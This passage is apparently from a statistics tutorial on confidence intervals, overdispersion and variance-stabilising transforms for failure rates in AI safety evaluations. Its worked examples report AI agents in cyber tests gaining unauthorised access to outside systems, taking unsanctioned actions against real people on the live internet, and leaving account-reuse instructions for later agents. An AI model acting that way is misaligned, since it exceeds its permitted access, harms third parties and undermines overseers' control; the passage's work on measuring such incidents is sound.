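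For the 40 failures in the running example, the two chi-square values are 57.2 and 108.9, so the interval is 28.6 to 54.5 failures. Over 2,000 trials, that is a failure rate of 1.43% to 2.72%, and Clopper-Pearson gives 1.43% to 2.71%. The intervals nearly agree because the two distributions have nearly the same variance. A Poisson count with mean μ has variance μ, and a binomial count with the same mean has variance μ(1 − p). At a failure rate of 2%, the binomial standard deviation is only 1% smaller.

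At a 40% failure rate, the binomial standard error is 23% smaller than the Poisson one. For 800 failures in 2,000 trials, Garwood's interval is 37.3% to 42.9% and Clopper-Pearson's is 37.8% to 42.2%, so the Poisson interval is nearly 30% wider. The Poisson model doesn't limit each trial to one failure, so for 90 failures in 100 trials, the interval's upper end would be about 111 failures. The binomial interval is better when every trial has a yes-or-no result, though the choice makes little difference when failures are rare.

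Garwood's interval has at least 95% coverage if the Poisson model is right. With zero events in an exposure of T, its upper end is 3.7/T, and the one-sided 95% bound is 3/T, so the rule of three works for any unit of exposure. A monitoring team that sees no incidents in 600 hours can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5 per 100 hours.

### What to divide by

The formula treats T as known, but evaluators have to choose its unit. Measuring T in runs is convenient but can hide large differences in how much opportunity each model had to fail. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports results on a simulated company network from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The median run took 15.4 hours for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Suppose the faster model averaged one harmful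 action per run and the slower one averaged two. The slower model would have a higher rate per run but a lower rate per hour, with 4.7 actions per 100 hours against 6.5.

The per-run figure is more useful to someone who will give the agent a fixed number of jobs. Someone who pays for supervision by the hour needs the hourly rate. A per-token rate is useful when hardware makes some runs faster than others, because tokens measure how much work the model does. A report that gives the exposure in several of these units lets readers work out the rate they need.

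When events are very rare, the denominator can matter far more than the choice of interval. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three of them in a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have had internet access. That is a rate of 2.1 per 100,000 transcripts, with a Garwood interval of 0.4 to 6.2. The fourth incident was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, in which the model also had internet access.

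Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Four in 481 million is less than one per 100 million, more than 2,500 times lower than the first rate. But the first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for signs of internet access. A model without internet access can't break into an outside system, so most of the additional transcripts increase the denominator without adding opportunities for this kind of failure.

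All four incidents also occurred in tests built by the same partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet, so the assumption that the events are independent is weak. A Poisson interval accounts for random variation around a steady rate, but the number of incidents may depend mostly on whether someone sets up another test in the same way.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

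In July 2026 AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks, where the agents had to find a protected piece of data. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

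Garwood's interval for 19 events is 11.4 to 29.7. With the run as the unit of exposure, the estimated rate is 15.6 actions per 100 runs, and the interval is 9.4 to 24.3. The interval would be reasonable if the actions had occurred independently and at the same rate in every run.

The 19 actions were not spread at random across the 122 runs. The average is 0.156 actions per run, and a Poisson model with that average gives each run a probability of 1 − e^(−0.156), or 14.4%, of containing at least one action. The expected number of affected runs is therefore about 17.6, but AISI found 10. If the actions had fallen on runs at random, the chance of all 19 landing in ten or fewer runs would be below one in ten million.

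AISI explains that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent. A run is also long enough for one action to lead to another. Willison (2026) describes a diagram from the technical report that follows an agent's activity over 34.5 hours.

Bunching makes the Poisson interval too narrow, because the formula treats every action as independent. If every episode produced exactly two actions, the variance of the total would be twice the Poisson value and the interval would need to be about 1.4 times as wide. For AISI's data, the correction depends on how the 17 Mythos 5 actions divide among that model's nine affected runs. The most even split has two actions in each of eight runs and one in the ninth, and the least even has nine in one run and one in each of the others. Depending on the split, a standard error calculated from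 the spread between runs is between 1.3 and 2.2 times the Poisson value. Models such as the negative binomial include this extra variation in the distribution.

### Counting actions or counting affected runs

An evaluator can avoid the problem of bunching within runs by treating each run as a yes-or-no trial, which fails if it contains any unsanctioned action. This method counts a run with nine such actions the same as a run with one. Here, 10 of 122 runs failed, or 8.2%, with a Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4%.

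This share is more useful for deciding whether an agent can run without supervision, since the first unsanctioned action may be enough to require a person to step in. It is a poor measure of total harm. A team that has to trace and undo every unsanctioned action needs the number of actions, and a model that rarely misbehaves but takes many such actions when it does could create more work for that team than a model that often takes just one.

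The number of actions also depends more on the investigators' definitions than the number of affected runs does. Investigators have to decide whether a series of messages to the same person is one action or several. Counting the messages separately would raise the count and make the Poisson interval narrower relative to the count, without any new evidence. The number of affected runs changes only if investigators disagree about whether a run contained anything out of scope. Organisations also count at different levels. AISI treated all 19 actions as part of one incident, so its 19 is not comparable with Anthropic's four incidents.

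Counting affected runs doesn't account for exposure, because a longer run has more time to go wrong. If the chance of a first action stayed constant over time, doubling the length of every run would raise the share of affected runs from 8.2% to about 15.7%. The lengths may also depend on the events here, since AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert that revealed the problem.

The runs are also not independent. One agent left public messages and instructions for reusing its accounts, and AISI found that later agents discovered and used them. In a number of runs, an error in the task prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended scope. Runs that share a faulty prompt or use material left by an earlier run tend to fail together, so even the Wilson interval is probably too narrow.

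### What pooling the models hides

The 8.2% figure combines seven models with very different results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. Together with AISI's totals, this count is enough to separate the models that took unsanctioned actions from those that did not.

| Model | Runs | Actions | Actions per 100 runs (Garwood) | Affected runs | Share of runs affected (Wilson) |
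|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 39.5 (23.0 to 63.3) | 9 | 20.9% (11.4% to 35.2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 5.7 (0.7 to 20.6) | 1 | 2.9% (0.5% to 14.5%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 (0 to 8.4) | 0 | 0% (0% to 8.0%) |
| All | 122 | 19 | 15.6 (9.4 to 24.3) | 10 | 8.2% (4.5% to 14.4%) |

Mythos 5's estimated share of affected runs, 20.9%, is well above the pooled interval. Someone who used the pooled result to decide whether to deploy that model would expect fewer than half as many affected runs as they would from the model's own estimate. The pooled figure is probably too high for the other models, but 44 clean runs across five models are too few to show that any one of them is safe.

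The pooled rate also depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. Mythos 5 had 43 of the 122 runs, or 35%. Weighting all seven models equally would give an average of 3.4% instead of 8.2%. The pooled interval estimates the rate for further runs with the same mix of models, which is rarely what a developer or regulator wants to know.

Differences between models, however, explain only a small part of the bunching. Giving each model its own Poisson rate lowers the expected number of affected runs from 17.6 to 16.0, still far above the 10 observed. For Mythos 5 alone, the Poisson model predicts 14 affected runs, but only nine occurred. If its 17 actions were spread at random over its 43 runs, they would fall in nine or fewer runs only about one time in 3,000. Separate rates are needed to describe the models fairly, but the Garwood intervals in the table are still too narrow, so the Wilson intervals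 are safer to report for each model.

Both kinds of interval apply at most to further runs of the same tests under the same conditions. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. It examined these 122 runs because an alert had already revealed a problem, and it is now auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour. A rate for its cyber evaluations in general would have to include the runs from those earlier evaluations, even if the audit finds nothing in them.

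## Variance-stabilising transforms

Garwood's interval assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean, and it has no simple adjustment for bunched failures. An alternative is to use a *variance-stabilising transform*, which converts the count to a scale where the standard error is about the same for every true rate. The evaluator computes an ordinary normal interval on that scale, widens it if failures are bunched, and converts both ends back. *The theory and application of transformation in statistics* traces the idea to a 1922 genetics paper by R. A. Fisher, who transformed proportions. M. S. Bartlett introduced the version for Poisson counts about 14 years later.

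### Deriving a transform by the delta method

A Poisson count with a true mean of 4 has a standard deviation of 2, and one with a true mean of 100 has a standard deviation of 10. The Wald interval uses a standard deviation estimated from the count itself, so a count that falls below the true mean also gets a standard error that is too small.

Suppose X has mean μ and variance V(μ), and g is a smooth function. Close to μ, a straight line approximates g:

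g(X) ≈ g(μ) + g′(μ)(X − μ).

Only the last term varies from one experiment to the next, so

variance of g(X) ≈ g′(μ)² V(μ).

This approximation is the *delta method*. To make the variance on the right equal to a constant c, the slope g′(μ) has to be √c/√V(μ), and integrating the slope gives the function:

g(μ) = √c ∫ dμ/√V(μ).

The transform is therefore the integral of one over the standard deviation. For a Poisson count, V(μ) = μ, and the integral of 1/√μ is 2√μ. The factor of 2 only changes the scale, so the simplest choice is √X. The slope of the square root at μ is 1/(2√μ), so the variance of √X is about μ/(4μ) = 1/4, whatever the true mean.

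The estimated failure rate p̂ from n independent trials has variance p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true failure rate. The integral of 1/√(p(1 − p)) is 2 arcsin√p, with the arcsine in radians. Dropping the factor of 2 gives the transform arcsin√p̂, whose variance is about 1/(4n).

Mandap (2026), in *Statistical Foundations for a Google Play User-Review Sentiment Index*, proves that the square root is the only increasing function that stabilises a Poisson variance to this order of approximation, apart from changes of scale and starting point. The logarithm, a common choice for plots of counts, overcorrects. The variance of log(1 + X) is about μ/(1 + μ)², which falls from 0.16 at a mean of 4 to 0.01 at a mean of 100. A logarithm stabilises the variance when the standard deviation is proportional to the mean.

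### The running example

The square root of 40 failures is 6.325. The standard error on the square-root scale is the square root of 1/4, or 0.5, and 1.96 times that is 0.98. The interval on this scale is therefore 5.345 to 7.305, and squaring both ends gives 28.6 to 53.4 failures. Garwood's interval is 28.6 to 54.5.

The arcsine transform turns the failure rate of 0.02 into arcsin(√0.02) = 0.1419, with a half-width of 0.98/√2,000 = 0.0219. The ends are 0.1200 and 0.1638, and squaring their sines gives an interval of 1.43% to 2.66% for the failure rate, compared with a Wilson interval of 1.47% to 2.71%. If the trials were independent, an evaluator would have little reason to prefer either transform to the methods already available.

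The transforms are more helpful once the evaluator allows for the bunching of failures on a few prompts. The design effect, which is the true variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if all trials were independent, is about 6 here when the target is the population of prompts. If the variance is six times the mean, the delta method gives √X a variance of 6/4 instead of 1/4. The half-width grows by a factor of √6, from 0.98 to 2.40, and the interval becomes

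(6.325 − 2.400)² to (6.325 + 2.400)², or 15.4 to 76.1 failures.

The transformed interval for the failure rate runs from 0.77% to 3.8%. The arcsine transform gives almost the same result. A Wald interval with the same correction would run from 0.50% to 3.50%. The transformed interval extends further above the estimate than below it, which is appropriate because the standard deviation is larger at higher failure rates.

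The same correction works for AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions, where the spread between runs made the standard error 1.3 to 2.2 times the Poisson value. The interval is 9.5 to 31.7 actions with the smaller factor and 4.9 to 42.4 with the larger, compared with Garwood's 11.4 to 29.7.

Squaring the lower end of the interval can hide an error when the count is small. With two failures and a design effect of 6, the lower end on the square-root scale is 1.41 − 2.40 = −0.99. Its square is 0.97, which looks like a reasonable lower limit. But the square root of a count can't be negative, so the evaluator should replace −0.99 with zero before squaring.

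### Corrections for small counts

The delta method approximates a curve with a straight line, which is least accurate for the square root near zero, where the curve bends most sharply. Anscombe (1948), in *The Transformation of Poisson, Binomial and Negative-Binomial Data*, added a constant inside each transform, chosen to make the variance as nearly constant as possible. For Poisson counts the transform is √(X + 3/8), and an evaluator converts back to a count by squaring and then subtracting 3/8. For proportions, the transform adds 3/8 to the failures and 3/4 to the trials.

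Freeman and Tukey (1950), in *Transformations Related to the Angular and the Square Root*, proposed √X + √(X + 1), which has a variance of about 1. For proportions they added two arcsines:

arcsin√(x/(n + 1)) + arcsin√((x + 1)/(n + 1)).

The variance of this *double arcsine* is within 6% of 1/(n + ½) in almost all cases where the expected number of failures is at least one.

The next table compares the Poisson versions, with Freeman and Tukey's divided by two so that all three should have a variance of 0.25.

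| Method | Variance at true mean 1 | Variance at true mean 4 | Interval for 40 failures | Upper limit for 0 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √X | 0.40 | 0.31 | 28.6 to 53.4 | 0.96 |
| √(X + 3/8) | 0.18 | 0.25 | 28.5 to 53.4 | 2.2 |
| (√X + √(X + 1))/2 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 28.5 to 53.4 | 1.7 |
| Garwood (exact) | – | – | 28.6 to 54.5 | 3.7 |

With 40 failures, the corrections make almost no difference. With no failures, all three transforms give an upper limit far below the exact limit of 3.7. If the true mean were 1, about 37% of experiments would produce no failures, and the plain square-root interval would then end at 0.96 and miss the true value. Anscombe's limit of 2.2 is better, but an experiment with a true mean just above it would still produce no failures, and so miss the true value, about 11% of the time, more than the permitted 2.5%.

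Freeman and Tukey's version has the most stable variance at a mean of 1, but its upper limit for zero failures is lower than Anscombe's. A stable variance alone does not make the interval accurate, because the interval also assumes a normal distribution, and a Poisson count with a small mean mostly takes only a few values. Adding one failure to the count before computing the upper limit removes most of the error. This gives upper limits of (√41 + 0.98)² = 54.5 for 40 failures and (1 + 0.98)² = 3.9 for none. An evaluator who has software for the exact interval has no reason to approximate it.

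### A transform for overdispersed counts

Instead of applying a design effect to the total, an evaluator could try to transform the count for each prompt. These counts are more variable than the Poisson model allows, and a common description of their variance is

V(μ) = μ + μ²/k.

This is the variance of the *negative binomial distribution*. The dispersion parameter k is small when the counts vary a great deal, and as k grows the variance approaches the Poisson value. Integrating one over the standard deviation now gives a multiple of

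√k sinh⁻¹√(x/k),

where sinh⁻¹ is the inverse hyperbolic sine, a function that is nearly straight close to zero and resembles a logarithm for large values. The transform has a variance of about 1/4, as the square root does for Poisson counts. Beall (1942), in *The transformation of data from entomological field experiments*, introduced this kind of transform for counts of insects on plots of land, so that the analysis of variance, a method that assumes equal variances, would apply to them.

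Anscombe also treated the negative binomial case. In its usual form, his correction replaces x/k with (x + 3/8)/(k − 3/4), so k has to be greater than 3/4. In the running example, the counts per prompt have a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 1.18. Solving the variance formula for k gives 0.2²/(1.18 − 0.2), or about 0.04. This makes k − 3/4 negative, so the transform is undefined.

The uncorrected version is defined but doesn't stabilise the variance. With k at 0.04, the transformed counts have a variance of 0.016, about a fifteenth of the intended 0.25. No other transform would help much, because 190 of the 200 prompts have a count of zero and any transform gives them all the same value. The square root of the total is more reliable because the total sums many prompts, but the design effect used to widen the interval comes from only ten prompts with failures, so it is also uncertain.

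Mandap addressed a related problem with "helpful" votes on app reviews, and rejected a negative binomial transform because it would require estimating a dispersion parameter.

### The dispute over the arcsine in regression

For decades, the arcsine transform was a standard first step in analysing how proportions depend on other variables. Warton and Hui (2011), in *The arcsine is asinine*, argue that ecologists should stop using it. Of 51 recent papers in the journal *Ecology* that analysed proportions, 20 used the arcsine transform and only 13 used *logistic regression*, which models the counts as binomial and assumes that the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), changes linearly with the other variables.

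Part of their case is that a difference between two arcsines has no everyday meaning, whereas a logistic regression coefficient gives the factor by which the odds change. An arcsine model's predictions can also go wrong. In a study of how much leaf area plants lose, the arcsine model predicted a loss of 0.42% both for leaves that take 19 days to expand and for leaves that take 5.35 days. For even faster leaves the predicted loss rose again, although the fitted slope implied that faster leaves lose less. The fitted line had gone below zero on the arcsine scale, and the conversion back turned negative values into positive ones, just as squaring −0.99 does in the interval for two failures. Logistic methods can't produce this error, because each value on their scale corresponds to a different proportion.

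Warton and Hui also point out that the variance 1/(4n) is constant only if every proportion comes from the same number of trials. And the approximation is poor near 0 and 100%, where failure rates in safety tests usually lie.

Their simulations compared two groups of observations, each observation a count out of 12 trials. Logistic regression and its mixed version, which adds a random effect for overdispersion, detected true differences more often than the arcsine transform at every sample size. Much of this advantage in small samples was spurious, because the logistic methods also reported too many differences when there were none. With three observations per group, the mixed model's false-positive rate was as high as 11% instead of 5%. After correction for this, its gain in power was usually 5 to 15% in small samples. On overdispersed data, logistic regression without the random effect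 had too high a false-positive rate however large the sample.

*Is the ArcSine transformation so asinine in the end?* defends the transform by criticising logistic regression for producing false positives. It is part of the documentation for ANOPA, a software package that tests proportions on the arcsine scale. Its example compares two groups of three participants, with three successes in one group and one success in the other. ANOPA finds no significant difference (p = 0.14), which the article presents as the only sensible answer with so little data.

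The example doesn't match Warton and Hui's design, in which three observations meant 36 trials per group. It does show a real weakness of logistic regression. Its likelihood-ratio test gives p = 0.051 on the same six participants, while Fisher's exact test, which needs no large-sample approximation, gives 0.40. The arcsine test has the same weakness to a lesser degree. For three successes against none, ANOPA reports a significant difference at p = 0.023, while the exact value is 0.10. ANOPA also objects that the logit, the log-odds scale of logistic regression, does not stabilise the variance, but this matters little because logistic regression takes the changing variance directly from the binomial distribution.

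Warton and Hui have the better argument when an evaluator wants to know how failure rates depend on things like the language or length of a prompt, provided the model allows for overdispersion and the data set is not tiny. Their objections apply much less to an interval for a single rate, because there is no slope to interpret and only one number of trials.

### Pooling studies with the double arcsine

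The double arcsine became popular in *meta-analysis*, which combines the results of separate studies, for reasons Lin and Xu (2020) explain in *Arcsine-based transformations for meta-analysis of proportions*. Meta-analysis usually weights each study by one over its variance. On the logit scale, the estimated variance depends on the number of events, so errors in the weights are correlated with errors in the estimates. A study with no events also needs a small number, usually 0.5, added to its counts. On an arcsine scale, the variance depends only on the sample size, and zeros need no special treatment.

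The double arcsine has a serious defect when studies differ in size, because the transform depends on n. *Double arcsine transform not appropriate for meta-analysis* (Röver and Friede, 2022) gives an example from surveys of hepatitis C. One survey found 32 cases among 16,557 people (0.193%) and another found 1 among 676 (0.148%). Their transformed values are 0.0443 and 0.0464, so the lower rate has the higher transformed value.

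Converting a pooled result back also requires a single sample size, and a meta-analysis has no obvious one. The usual choice was the harmonic mean of the sample sizes, which depends mostly on the small studies. *Seriously misleading results using inverse of Freeman-Tukey double arcsine transformation in meta-analysis* (Schwarzer, Chemaitelly and colleagues, 2019) combined five hepatitis C surveys with between 29 and more than 200,000 participants, whose harmonic mean sample size is 85. The pooled prevalence was exactly zero, with a confidence interval from zero to zero, even though the surveys had found infections. Three other methods, assuming one common prevalence, gave between 1.94 and 1.96 infections per 1,000 people. In an analysis that allowed prevalence to vary, the double arcsine gave 1.96 with the arithmetic mean of the sample sizes and 1.59 with the geometric mean, and the data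 don't show which is right.

*Domain of Inverse Double Arcsine Transformation* (2018) shows that the conversion back behaves erratically near both 0% and 100%, so using success rates instead of failure rates doesn't avoid the problem.

Defenders of the method have proposed better choices for the sample size used in converting back. Röver and Friede answer that the problem arises earlier, when the transform puts studies of different sizes on different scales, and that a better conversion back may only hide it. They accept the double arcsine for a single proportion, its original purpose. For pooling, they suggest the plain arcsine or a model that works with the counts directly. Lin and Xu, like Schwarzer and colleagues, prefer models of the counts.

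Some researchers still use it, including on the accuracy of machine-learning models. Klingwort, Leach and Burger (2026), in *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing*, applied it to 86 accuracies from 20 studies of satellite images. They call it the preferred transform "after some controversy", citing Doi and Xu's 2021 reply to its critics, and report that the alternatives left the data further from a normal distribution. Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs (2025), in *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models*, used it on 195 accuracies of programs that classify the sentiment of tweets, partly because accuracies near 100% make the variance unstable on the logit scale.

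These reasons don't answer Röver and Friede's objection, but the choice probably did little harm in the satellite study. Sampling error made up about a millionth of the total variance there, so stabilising it could improve very little. Almost all the rest came from real differences between and within studies. Neither analysis deals with counts of harmful outputs, where low rates and unequal sample sizes would make the defect more dangerous. The medical meta-analysis *Cardiovascular Events After Chimeric Antigen Receptor T-Cell Therapy* is a safer precedent because it keeps the double arcsine but repeats the analysis with a mixed logistic model to see whether the conclusions change.

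### Plotting, combining categories and planning

Transforms are still convenient for plotting many counts together. Counts of 4, 25 and 100 from equal exposures become 2, 5 and 10 on a square-root axis, each with an error bar of ±0.98, so a reader can compare them without allowing for different bar lengths. Lin and Xu recommend arcsine-based transforms for plots of individual studies for a similar reason. If failures are bunched, the bars have to be longer, and they are equal in length only if the design effect is the same for every count.

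Suppose we want to combine the failure rates of two categories of request, each with 200 trials, and there was one failure in the first category and nine in the second. If we weight the raw rates by one over their estimated variances, the first category gets almost nine times the weight of the second, and the combined rate is 0.9% instead of the overall 2.5%. The plain arcsine gives the categories equal weight because they have equal numbers of trials, but the combined rate is still 2.0%. When rates are low and unequal, averaging the transformed rates and converting back gives a lower result than averaging the rates themselves.

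This bias can be large. In the running example, averaging the arcsines of the 200 prompts' failure rates and converting back gives 0.12%, a sixteenth of the actual 2%. Averaging on a transformed scale is therefore reasonable only when the categories plausibly share one failure rate. Otherwise, the evaluator should average the raw rates with weights fixed in advance, such as each category's share of expected use.

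A stable variance is useful for planning because the evaluator can choose a sample size without knowing the failure rate exactly. If the upper end of the interval should be at most 25% above the estimate, then (√x + 0.98)² must be at most 1.25x, which requires 69 failures. At a failure rate of 2%, that means about 3,450 independent trials. With a design effect of 6, the evaluator needs six times as many trials, about 20,700, assuming they add new prompts and keep to ten responses for each. Sample-size formulas for comparing two models often use the arcsine in the same way, through Cohen's h, which is twice the difference between the two arcsines.

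## How differences between prompts change the variance

The design effect in the running example is about 6 because the model's failure rate differs between prompts. The model failed every time on one prompt, some of the time on nine and never on the other 190. Such differences can widen the interval, narrow it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the evaluator collected the data and which target the interval is for.

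### One response per prompt

Suppose an evaluator draws a prompt at random from a population and samples one response. Let Y be 1 if the response fails and 0 otherwise, and let p be the failure probability of the prompt. Chance enters twice, in the choice of the prompt and in the sampling of the response. The *law of total variance* adds the two contributions:

variance of Y = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

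The first term is the variance of the response once the prompt is known, averaged over prompts. The second is the variance from the choice of prompt. If p̄ is the average of p over the population, the variance of p is the average of p² minus p̄². The sum is therefore

(p̄ − average of p²) + (average of p² − p̄²) = p̄(1 − p̄).

If n prompts are drawn independently and each gets one response, the number of failures has the binomial variance n p̄(1 − p̄), where p is a prompt's probability of failure and p̄ is its average over the population of prompts. This variance doesn't depend on how much the prompts differ, because the average of p² cancels when the variance within prompts is added to the variance between them.

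Two populations of prompts can have the same 2% failure rate even if every prompt in the first fails 2% of the time, while in the second 2% of prompts always fail and the rest never do. If an evaluator draws 2,000 prompts from either population and samples one response to each, the number of failures has the same binomial distribution. The ordinary binomial intervals are therefore valid for the population's failure rate in both cases. The evaluator doesn't need to know which population the prompts came from, and couldn't tell from the data, because one response per prompt isn't enough to distinguish a prompt that always fails from one that failed by chance.

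### The same prompts again

For the fixed-set target, the prompts stay the same in every repetition, so the variance from choosing them disappears. The trials are still independent, but their failure probabilities differ. The number of failures then has a *Poisson-binomial distribution*, the distribution of a sum of independent yes-or-no trials with unequal probabilities. With m responses to each of k prompts, its variance is

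m Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = mk p̄(1 − p̄) − m Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²,

where p̄ is now the average over the k prompts in the test. The first term on the right is the binomial variance. The second is never negative, so differences between prompts can only make the variance smaller than binomial. A prompt that always fails adds the same number of failures to every rerun and therefore no variance.

To use the formula, the evaluator has to estimate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) for each prompt. If a prompt has x failures in ten responses, x(10 − x)/9 is an unbiased estimate of its contribution to the variance, 10pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The divisor is 9 rather than 10 for the same reason that a sample variance divides by n − 1. In the running example, the prompt with ten failures contributes 0 and the prompt with eight contributes 1.8. Each of the other prompts with failures contributes 2.8 if it has five failures, 2.3 if it has three, 1.8 if it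 has two and 1.0 if it has one. These contributions add up to an estimated variance of 17.6, less than half the binomial variance of 39.2.

The 190 prompts without failures also contribute nothing, although some of them may have a small chance of failing. This doesn't bias the total, because a prompt that has a 1% chance of failing on each try contributes 0 in about 90% of tests and 1 in about 9%, which averages to the correct value of about 0.1.

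With one response per prompt, the estimate is undefined because its divisor is zero. The evaluator can use the binomial variance instead. For a fixed set of prompts, this is too large if the prompts differ in failure probability, but it is never too small.

*From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) reports intervals for the fixed-set target on programming benchmarks, and labels them "fixed-task" intervals. The paper's new model solves 69.3% of HumanEval, with a half-width of 1.0 percentage point. If HumanEval's 164 problems were a sample of independent problems, one attempt at each would give a half-width of about 7 points for the population target. Unlimited attempts would reduce this only to 5 points if half the variance came from differences between problems. Without the label, a reader could take the 1.0 as the uncertainty about programming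 problems in general and be far too confident.

### Several responses to each sampled prompt

In the third case, the evaluator samples k prompts from a population and m responses to each. The average within-prompt variance of a prompt's count is m times the average of p(1 − p). The choice of prompt adds the variance of mp, which is m² times the variance of p. Because the first part grows in proportion to m and the second in proportion to m², the variance of p no longer cancels out to leave the binomial variance.

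Let ρ (rho) be the variance of p divided by p̄(1 − p̄). Substituting this into the sum gives

variance of one prompt's count = m p̄(1 − p̄) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Statisticians call ρ the *intraclass correlation*, because it is also the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. If ρ is 0, all prompts have the same failure probability and the binomial variance is right. If ρ is 1, each prompt either always fails or never does, so m responses to a prompt contain no more information than one, and the design effect is m. With one response per prompt (m = 1), the design effect is 1 for any ρ.

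A small correlation can increase the variance as much as a large one if there are many responses per prompt. With 100 responses per prompt and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, about the same as in the running example.

To estimate the design effect, the evaluator divides the variance of the counts per prompt by the variance expected under a binomial model. In the running example, the counts have a variance of 1.18. A binomial count with ten trials and a 2% failure rate has a variance of 10 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.196. The ratio, called the *dispersion statistic*, is 6.0. If all 2,000 trials were independent with the same failure rate, it would be close to 1 and rarely above 1.3. The excess variation is called *overdispersion*. Solving 1 + 9ρ = 6.0 gives ρ = 0.56.

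The *effective sample size* is the number of trials divided by the design effect, here 2,000/6.0, or 333. For the population target, the 2,000 responses give about as much precision as 333 responses, each to a different prompt. Even unlimited responses to the same 200 prompts would give only as much precision as about 360 such responses.

### Three intervals from the same 40 failures

The three variances give three different normal intervals for the same estimate of 2%.

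| What the calculation assumes about a repetition | Variance of the total | Standard error of the rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 200 prompts, ten new responses each | 17.6 | 0.21% | 1.6% to 2.4% |
| 2,000 independent trials with one failure rate | 39.2 | 0.31% | 1.4% to 2.6% |
| 200 new prompts, ten responses each | 235 | 0.77% | 0.5% to 3.5% |

The pooled binomial interval in the middle row is about one and a half times the correct width for the fixed set and well under half the correct width for the population. Zhou and colleagues found errors in the same two directions in their programming tests. The pooled interval would have been right if the evaluator had run one trial on each of 2,000 prompts.

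For the population target, about 93% of the variance comes from the choice of prompts. If the prompts stayed the same, the variance would fall from 235 to 17.6. A rerun on the same prompts would therefore provide almost no information about the results on a new set.

The interval in the last row is a Wald interval with a larger standard error, so a Wilson interval is again the better choice. With an effective sample size of 333 and a rate of 2%, the Wilson interval runs from 0.96% to 4.1%, although this calculation treats the design effect as known.

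### Clustered standard errors

Evaluators can get the population standard error without estimating ρ. A *cluster* is a group of trials that share something and so tend to fail together, such as all the responses to one prompt. Miller recommends the *clustered standard error*, a method from the social sciences. It adds the products of the deviations of every pair of trials in the same cluster to the ordinary variance:

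clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)).

Here SE is the standard error for independent trials, n is the number of trials, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different trials i and j within the same cluster. If failures cluster, the two scores in many pairs deviate from s̄ in the same direction, so the products of their deviations are positive and the standard error grows. If the trials in a cluster are unrelated, the products cancel on average.

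When every prompt has ten responses, the formula reduces to the square root of Σ (x − 0.2)² divided by the number of trials, where x is the number of failures for a prompt and 0.2 is the average of x. The sum is 234, so the standard error is √234/2,000, or 0.76%. A small correction for having estimated the average raises this to the 0.77% in the table. The evaluator can also average the ten scores for each prompt and apply the ordinary formula to the 200 averages, which Miller recommends when a test includes repeated responses.

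The clustered standard error allows clusters of different sizes and any form of dependence between trials in the same cluster. The clusters must be independent of one another, and there must be many of them, because the method estimates the variance from the differences between clusters. With few clusters the estimate tends to be too small, so analysts often replace 1.96 with the value from the t distribution, which is 2.09 for 20 clusters and 1.97 for 200.

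That correction does little for the running example, where the problem is that only ten of the 200 prompts have any failures. The prompt with ten failures accounts for 41% of the sum of 234. The dispersion statistic would have been 4.7 if the evaluator had drawn a harmless prompt in its place, and 6.8 if the evaluator had drawn a second prompt like it in place of a harmless one.

This uncertainty affects coverage, because a sample that misses the worst prompts gives a lower estimate and a smaller standard error. Suppose the true rate is 2% and prompts as bad as the worst two in the example make up 1% of the population. About 13% of samples of 200 prompts would contain none of them. If the other failures in such a sample were the same as in the example, the total would be 22. The clustered interval would run from 0.25% to 1.95% and exclude the true rate. The Wilson interval at that sample's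 own effective size of 573 would run from 0.5% to 2.3% and include it.

### Zero failures in clustered trials

If all 2,000 responses pass, every prompt has zero failures, so the clustered standard error is zero and the dispersion statistic is zero divided by zero. The data contain no information about ρ, because this result could come from a model whose rare failures are spread evenly over all prompts or from one that always fails on a few unusual prompts.

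The evaluator can still limit the share of prompts that would produce at least one failure in ten responses. None of the 200 prompts did, so by the rule of three the 95% upper bound on that share is 3/200, or 1.5%. A prompt with failure probability p produces at least one failure in ten responses with a probability between p and 10p. It is close to 10p when p is small and equal to p when the prompt always fails. The bound on the failure rate therefore lies between a tenth of 1.5% and 1.5% itself:

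3/2,000 = 0.15% if failures are spread evenly, and 3/200 = 1.5% if each prompt always or never fails.

An evaluator who makes no assumptions about ρ has to report a bound of 1.5% for the population target, because ten responses per prompt then count no more than one would. If failures from an earlier model suggested a design effect of 6, the bound would be roughly 3/333, or 0.9%. That figure assumes that the new model's failures are as concentrated as the old one's. It is also approximate, because with no failures the exact bound depends on the whole distribution of p and not only on ρ.

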